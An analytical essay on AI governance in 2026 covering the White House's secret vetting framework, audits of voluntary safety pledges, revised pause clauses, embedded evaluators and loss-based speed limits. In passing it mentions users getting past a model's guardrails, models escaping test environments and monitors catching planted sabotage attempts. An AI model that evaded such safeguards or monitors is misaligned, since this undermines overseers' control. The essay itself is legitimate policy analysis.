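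The framework excludes open models, whose release cannot be reversed. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) pointed out in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, which makes covering them less urgent. A voluntary American scheme would also do little about Chinese models. As one lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework was never the right tool for those. But it would also exclude an American company that planned to publish dangerous weights, and testing such a model before release could prevent harm that later testing could not. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

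Other governments do not know their status either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any would count as trusted partners, and Britain did not respond to Axios' questions. If none do, the UK AI Security Institute might have to wait for models it used to test alongside its American counterpart, and a developer that says it informed "governments" may have informed only one.

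Tillipman accepts that companies would game a test almost immediately if the government published its prompts, attack methods or scoring rules, but she objects to keeping secret the standard itself and the decision on which models meet it. Publishing the number of days of access, the duties of each side and the form of the result would not help anyone cheat on the test.

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump in a letter on September 9 to publish the framework. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator.

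The argument about entrenchment is plausible but easy to overstate. According to Axios, many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework, so they would have no review to prepare for. The harm falls mainly on a company that is catching up with the leaders, because it cannot tell how close it is to the threshold or what it will have to do then. The big companies also helped to write the rules, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

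The federal framework is secret, so when a company says that it followed the framework, people who have not read it cannot tell whether that was difficult.

### Does the voluntary system work as licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article in Lawfare, argues at length that the government has in effect begun to license frontier models. The administration showed in June that it could take a model off the market. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and OpenAI agreed. It then permitted the wider release, and later adopted a framework that it would not publish. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together they do, and that the administration took them without explicit authority from Congress.

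Tillipman's argument, also published in Lawfare, relies on the government's power as a customer. The major developers all sell to the federal government and want to sell more. Without a new law or any mention of a "license", an agency could give a bidder a better score if its models had been through the government's review, then later refuse bids from companies whose models had not. A contractor that uses another company's model could pass the same demand on to that company.

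Two precedents support her argument. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies but quickly became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Energy Department has already turned a 2025 order against "woke AI" into a contract clause, which it can enforce by ending the contract.

These two claims rest on different evidence. For 13 days in the summer, GPT-5.6 was under something very like a licence. Officials asked OpenAI to wait and reportedly approved its first customers, and OpenAI launched the model after officials agreed. If other launches worked the same way, Conner is right about the whole system.

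Fable 5 fits less well because the government acted after Anthropic had put the model on sale, which is closer to a product recall. Conner writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but its stated reason in this case was that users could get past Fable's guardrails. A company that cooperated with every review might have faced the same order. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

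Other companies may have concluded that refusing a White House request was a bad idea after seeing how the administration treated Anthropic in a separate dispute. After a disagreement over a defence contract, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, though a court temporarily blocked both measures. Axios quoted a source who said that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

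Too little is public about later launches to settle the question. OpenAI says it released GPT-6 Astra in September because its own safety framework allowed it to. Officials may also have approved the release privately, as they did for GPT-5.6, or they may have had no say. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell advance notice from a request for permission, which seems to me Conner's best point.

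The system gives companies less protection than ordinary licensing does. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision by some date, and appeal a refusal, but the June order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and review by judges. He is partly worried about favouritism. In his hypothetical example, a president with a secret list of trusted partners gives one political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other.

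Tillipman's claim is more of a forecast, because the framework's terms did not exist when she wrote in June and no agency could have required companies to take part. Her mechanism would also do only part of what Conner describes. A procurement rule could push a developer to submit its model for testing, but would not by itself make the developer wait for the result before selling to the public.

Even if no mandate follows, Tillipman's forecast matters for how well participation signals safety, because careless developers will also take part if it improves their chance of winning contracts. She also warns against reading the covered designation as a seal of approval, since it means only that the government considers a model's abilities serious enough for special handling.

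### The White House Accord

The accord that six AI companies signed with Trump on September 29 added little to the record of advance notice to governments. A company can adopt the internal controls, audits and board oversight that the accord calls for without telling the government about a model before launch. Officials might eventually see an auditor's findings, but that is different from a company promising to give them a model by a certain date.

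The accord is also only morally binding. No statute backs it, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but not a penalty for breaking the accord itself. That displeasure could still harm a company, as it had harmed Anthropic earlier in the year. The accord may therefore influence what companies do, but observers will not know whether a signatory complied out of conviction or prudence.

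### An informed judge, or a useful friend

A developer's decision to bring officials in early can be read favourably, because it exposes the company to people who can find its mistakes, and that is a bigger risk if its safeguards are weak. This reading was strengthened in one way in 2026, when the Commerce Department showed that it would act when it thought a model's safeguards had failed.

On the less favourable reading, the company gives officials early access to win their goodwill. Those officials may then be slower to support strict laws, and they may buy the product. Within days of the June order, OpenAI promised to cooperate, and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman points out that agreeing to a voluntary system is also the best argument against a compulsory one, and that the companies expected to help write its terms.

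The threat of export controls supports both readings, because it gives a careless developer more reason to fear what testers will find but also more reason to fear looking uncooperative. Once the second fear is stronger, every developer invites testers in, and observers learn nothing from the invitation. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Google may have sincerely wanted to find problems, but by then it would have been unwise for any large developer to launch a model built for hacking or defence without giving the government early access.

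The test results would be much better evidence than the invitation to test. A developer that regularly let officials publish unfavourable findings would be taking a risk that a careless developer would want to avoid. The halt to CAISI's public reporting therefore matters a great deal. Officials may have been better informed in the second half of 2026 than ever before, but the public had less information than it did after the Claude test of 2024.

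In the latest case, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

In their public response on December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

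Private notice makes sense here because a published attack would help criminals before anyone could repair the affected systems. It is also harder to fake than most briefings. Officials cannot easily verify a general claim that a model is dangerous, but the NSA's mathematicians can check whether an attack on an encryption method works. The public cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat.

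The NSA is an expert judge but not a neutral one, because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. It can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. Telling the agency therefore doesn't replace telling the people who maintain the affected systems, some of whom may be in other countries. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

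If the Times report is right, the companies did not do everything the NSA wanted. That counts against the view that they gave notice only to please the government, since a company seeking only favour would probably have announced a pause. But continuing the research also suits their commercial interests, and restricting access to the findings partly meets the NSA's request. Outsiders will be able to judge the notice better once the affected systems are repaired and the companies can publish what they told the agency and when.

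## Audits of earlier promises: how often developers did what they said

The credibility of the companies' assurances about cryptography depends partly on whether they kept earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find out. It examines the commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

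### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight commitments included testing by outsiders, sharing information with governments, protecting model weights, and publishing reports on what models can do. They suit an audit because no company could later rewrite them on its own. But their wording was loose, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original. For each of the 16 companies, they searched what the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

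Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A company has a lot of room to claim it kept its word when two people reading the same documents disagree this often about whether it did.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

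The companies did badly on telling governments about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government, both for their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. A company could therefore earn the point by having an agreement, however little it told the institute.

The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their security, since a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

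Some of the points were easy to get. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made sound and images, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that produce either. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps with marketing.

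A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company can keep more promises than another and still score lower. For example, a company that keeps 20 of the 30 promises but publishes evidence for only 10 scores 33%, while one that keeps 12 and documents them all scores 40%.

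The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. For both reasons, 53% is closer to the share of promises for which a patient reader could find some evidence on the companies' own websites than to the share the companies kept.

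### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covered nine companies and 37 indicators in its summer edition. Its staff collected company documents, test results, news reports, and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

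Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4, where 4 is an A). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+ (1.32), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Wang and colleagues' study puts the top four companies in the same order, except that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. This agreement is only mild confirmation, because both audits depend mainly on what companies choose to publish.

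OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The lower grade may not mean the company's conduct got worse, because the institute had since added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new.

The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI also told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A developer can therefore keep a promise to test before release while its staff spend weeks using a model that outsiders have not finished testing. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so the reviewers could make this specific criticism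 only of OpenAI.

The index comes closest to measuring conduct when it assesses how companies treat whistleblowers. Reviewers compared companies' policies on employees who raise concerns with reports of how the companies had treated such people. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, they found that the record did not match the policy. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

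Elsewhere, the institute acknowledged that it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Its own priorities also affect the grades, since companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades do not reflect the training halts, the withheld model or the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November.

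### Three lapses and the companies' replies

Journalists can sometimes get information that a scorecard cannot capture, because insiders at a company or government talk to them. They reported three prominent lapses in 2024 and 2025, and in each case the company could say that it had not promised exactly what its critics thought.

After the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute such access, that Anthropic had released new models in March without doing so, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The summit's published statement gave no dates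 or terms of access, so it is debatable whether any company broke a specific promise. Anthropic did let British and American testers examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024.

The second lapse is easier to establish. Google had promised the White House to publish a report with every significant new model. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short initial safety document about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model, and a developer could postpone almost any report by calling its launch an experiment. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British institute,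 had examined the model.

In the third case, OpenAI may have had no promise to break, since it had never committed to a minimum testing period. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. A few days later it published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which endorsed automated tests on the grounds that the company was releasing models more often.

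Automated tests may well have found as much in a few days as people used to find in a month. Outsiders could not tell, because the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. Still, if a company cites its long safety testing as evidence of care, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, observers can fairly point out when the testing gets shorter.

### How promises to pause changed

The commitments most similar to the 2026 delays are clauses in safety frameworks that required a company to stop training or withhold a model under certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI both later revised their clauses.

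| Date | Company | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safety measures fall behind, except possibly in an "extreme emergency" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Do not release a model that poses more than "medium" risk |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but perhaps lower the standard if a rival reaches the same capability without equivalent ones |
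| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release a High model only with sufficient safeguards, and halt development of a Critical one until standards for it exist; perhaps adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors, with no general promise to pause |

PC Gamer quoted the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy allowed an exception only in emergencies, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version replaced this with a much more ordinary condition, that a competitor was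 about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. From then on, the promise to pause depended on what other companies did, but this condition was in a footnote and easy to miss.

Anthropic also made smaller changes. In 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, because frequent tests had left staff too little time for thorough ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third safety level to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level for the first time the same month. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model had little effect on the risks the level was meant to address. The argument is reasonable, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic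 added a threshold for models that could help a state develop weapons.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it:

- Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
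- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It turned its more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

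The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the two situations in which the company still promises to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff or has set off a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

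Neither situation covers a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. A promise to pause would be most useful to the public in such a race, and also hardest to keep. In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. The delay that Amodei announced in November seems to be one of these optional pauses.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

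The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. Anthropic can answer that it never trained or released a model in breach of the clause. It changed the policy before reaching the levels that worried it, published its reasons, and kept its existing safeguards in place.

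Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would prevent it from doing useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They preferred the third option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they wrote that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and had failed to correct it.

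They are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. But the episode is still a reason to trust the company's future promises less. A promise constrains a company only if the company keeps it when that becomes burdensome. Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, and the consequences were fairly mild. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade of the nine, a B-.

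Auditors can reach opposite verdicts on such a case depending on which text they use. Anthropic complied with the policy in force at each moment, but it withdrew its best-known promise, which it made in 2023. Holding a developer to its original promises is stricter, and sometimes unfair to a company that has learned something since. But a developer can always pass an audit against its current policy if it edits its promises in time.

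Strict rules also give a company a reason to decide that its model has not passed a threshold, if passing it would mean an expensive pause. A count of broken promises would not show this effect. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. Looser rules may therefore lead to more honest reports of danger while making it less certain what the company will do next.

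The institute's index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies that weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had set up a durable alternative.

### OpenAI's halt clause and Astra

OpenAI's 2025 revision was also looser in some respects. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one it judged high-risk if it had taken suitable precautions. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the revision to growing pressure on developers to launch quickly.

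The clause about rivals has more conditions than that headline suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. Outsiders would learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used the clause, but they would still have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about the risk.

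The same version required OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level in hacking, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Astra reached that point before the update existed. OpenAI announced its suspicions about the model in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

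OpenAI had only said that it "expected" to update the framework in time, so it broke no promise by being late. The stopping rule is harder to assess, because OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra and wrote that the rest already met its new security requirements. OpenAI followed its rule if those requirements amounted to the Critical standard, but it should have stopped all the work if they were only a first step towards one. The 2025 framework contains no description of a Critical standard that an outsider could use to tell which was the case.

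OpenAI's conduct fits the purpose of the rule fairly well. It acted on a suspicion, and its monitoring used, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also applied the Critical label to its own model, although it had a commercial reason to find that the evidence fell just short. But OpenAI had put off writing the hardest part of the rule until it was needed, and then had to write it while a valuable product was waiting.

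### A comparison from the chemical industry

AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, but the chemical industry has a longer record. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's bad reputation. A deadly accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 had done much to create that reputation. Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but faced no explicit penalty if they did not.

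King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the members became cleaner. They used the figures on releases of listed toxic chemicals that American law requires factories to report to the government, rather than the companies' accounts of the programme. They took the figures for 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to the more poisonous substances. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry, so that a company would not look bad just because it was large or in a dirty industry. Then they compared members with chemical companies outside the programme.

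The members improved more slowly than the non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work. Lenox later explained that when the public cannot tell chemical companies apart, one company's accident damages them all, so each gains from the others' efforts and is tempted to cut back on its own. A programme may also attract companies with poor records, which have the most to gain from looking responsible.

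The study does not prove that joining made companies dirtier, because companies were not assigned to the programme at random and members may have differed from non-members in ways the comparison missed. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner during these years, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An audit that checked only whether members had adopted the codes and whether their pollution had fallen could therefore have mistakenly credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

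The industry told the same newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He found that successful programmes tend to have outsiders who check compliance and some outside force, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, that disciplines members. Anthropic has adopted part of this by promising to commission an outside review of its compliance with its own policy about once a year. The review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they made its models safer.

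Nobody has yet been able to repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. Doing so would require figures that every developer had to report in the same way, such as how often models escaped their test environments or how long staff used a model before anyone outside had tested it. It would also require a comparison group of developers that had promised nothing. DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety framework by the summer of 2026, but they differ from the American leaders in so many other ways, including their models' capabilities, that any difference in their records would be hard to attribute to the promises.

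## How an outsider could check a delay or a briefing

When a developer announces that it has held back a model, outsiders can see only that no model has appeared. They would see the same thing if the developer had never planned a launch, if the model did not work yet, or if staff were busy using it to build the next one. A company that announces a delay is therefore making several claims at once, and they need different evidence:

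- There was a delay. An internal schedule from before the decision would show the original date.
- Safety was the reason. Test results and messages from the days before the decision would help, as would proof that the company had enough computers to launch on time.
- The company spent the time on safety work. Records of what its staff and computers did during the delay would show this.
- The company met its condition for resuming. Somebody has to compare the results with a condition that the company wrote down before it knew them.

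Nearly all of this evidence is inside the company. The public can benefit from it if the company lets an outsider examine it or publishes measurements that are hard to fake, if an employee talks, or if a court can punish a false account.

A company can, at little expense, help outsiders check that it has not changed its planned launch date or its condition for resuming. It writes both down, runs the document through a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the text from the fingerprint, provided the company first adds some random characters to defeat guessing. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text is the same. Security researchers already do this to prove when they found a flaw. A dishonest company could publish fingerprints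 of several plans and later reveal whichever plan suited it, so the public would have to insist on one fingerprint per model. Even then, the fingerprint would not prove that the company meant to follow the plan.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singled out this line as the essay's most useful admission.

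That choice can affect what readers conclude even if every published sentence is true. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

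Amodei's remedy is to embed evaluators in the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees have company hardware, a place to work, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material, and details of its models' architecture. Its stated reasons are that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with competitors, and that architecture is easy to leak but seldom relevant to risk. It encourages staff to share everything else as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

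These exclusions would not prevent METR from checking when Anthropic had planned to train or launch a model. Legal privilege could make it harder to check the reason for a delay, because lawyers probably review sensitive announcements before they are published, and METR could not see their advice on the wording.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
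|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic decides a narrow study needs | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as at level 2 |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides which passages fall into the categories it may remove, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports. METR may tell readers how much access it had. If Anthropic removed something important, METR's comment on the removal might be the public's only sign of it.

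Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower terms so far. SecureBio, which researches biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. For a pilot review of the February report, Anthropic gave SecureBio the unedited text and 110 further pages, and answered more than 70 questions over two months, but kept the right to block or edit the review. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty.

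The evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment this autumn but received free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

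Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to publish something that would discourage them. Anthropic thinks funding for independent evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, and it aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support them.

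### What METR has published so far

METR has already published conclusions that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. On October 20, it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. However, METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR did this review under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block it, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

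The public got less from METR's largest study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed employees and examined internal data from August 12 to October 29. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

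Redactions should be less of a problem when METR checks a delay, because a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model from a sentence such as "Anthropic had scheduled this run for mid-November and did not start it." In its study, METR found it especially useful to know the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. If METR published that date for each new model, along with the dates on which training finished and capabilities researchers began using the model, outsiders could see whether Anthropic was keeping to its 14-day wait.

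Some critics think METR cannot do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties.

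These would be serious defects in a regulator, and Anthropic invites the comparison by citing bank supervisors as its precedent. But METR needs no power over Anthropic to report whether a training run began in November, and outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement just before an awkward delay. The social ties are harder to discount, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the people who did. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and such a law could also stop companies from removing them at will.

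Other developers have given METR access for shorter periods. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. The pilot ended in March, before any of the year's announced delays.

Evaluators need more than access for their findings to be comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, led the 2019 report on GPT-2's release. At a conference in October, she said that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. She also warned that testing a model without the software around it may miss much of what the whole system can do.

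### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, a measurement that developers normally keep secret. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. A better model, which typically gives the correct word a probability of 1/7, has a loss of about 1.95.

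OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could therefore see from just 13 numbers a large change in OpenAI's progress that they could not have measured themselves.

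*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal to use loss to set a speed limit for AI developers. Companies could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. For example, they might agree not to train a model to a loss below 0.50 on a given text until their monitors caught 95% of planted sabotage attempts. Developers can usually forecast loss from smaller runs, so a company would know before starting a large run whether it had to wait.

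Such a rule would be easier to check than Anthropic's promise to wait until it is satisfied with its progress. Both numbers would exist before the pause, and an evaluator could measure them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common limit would require the companies to measure loss on the same text.

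Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), explains them with figures. The most basic is that loss does not measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. Scores for four older OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of overall capability show how much this leaves out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also includes the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

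| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

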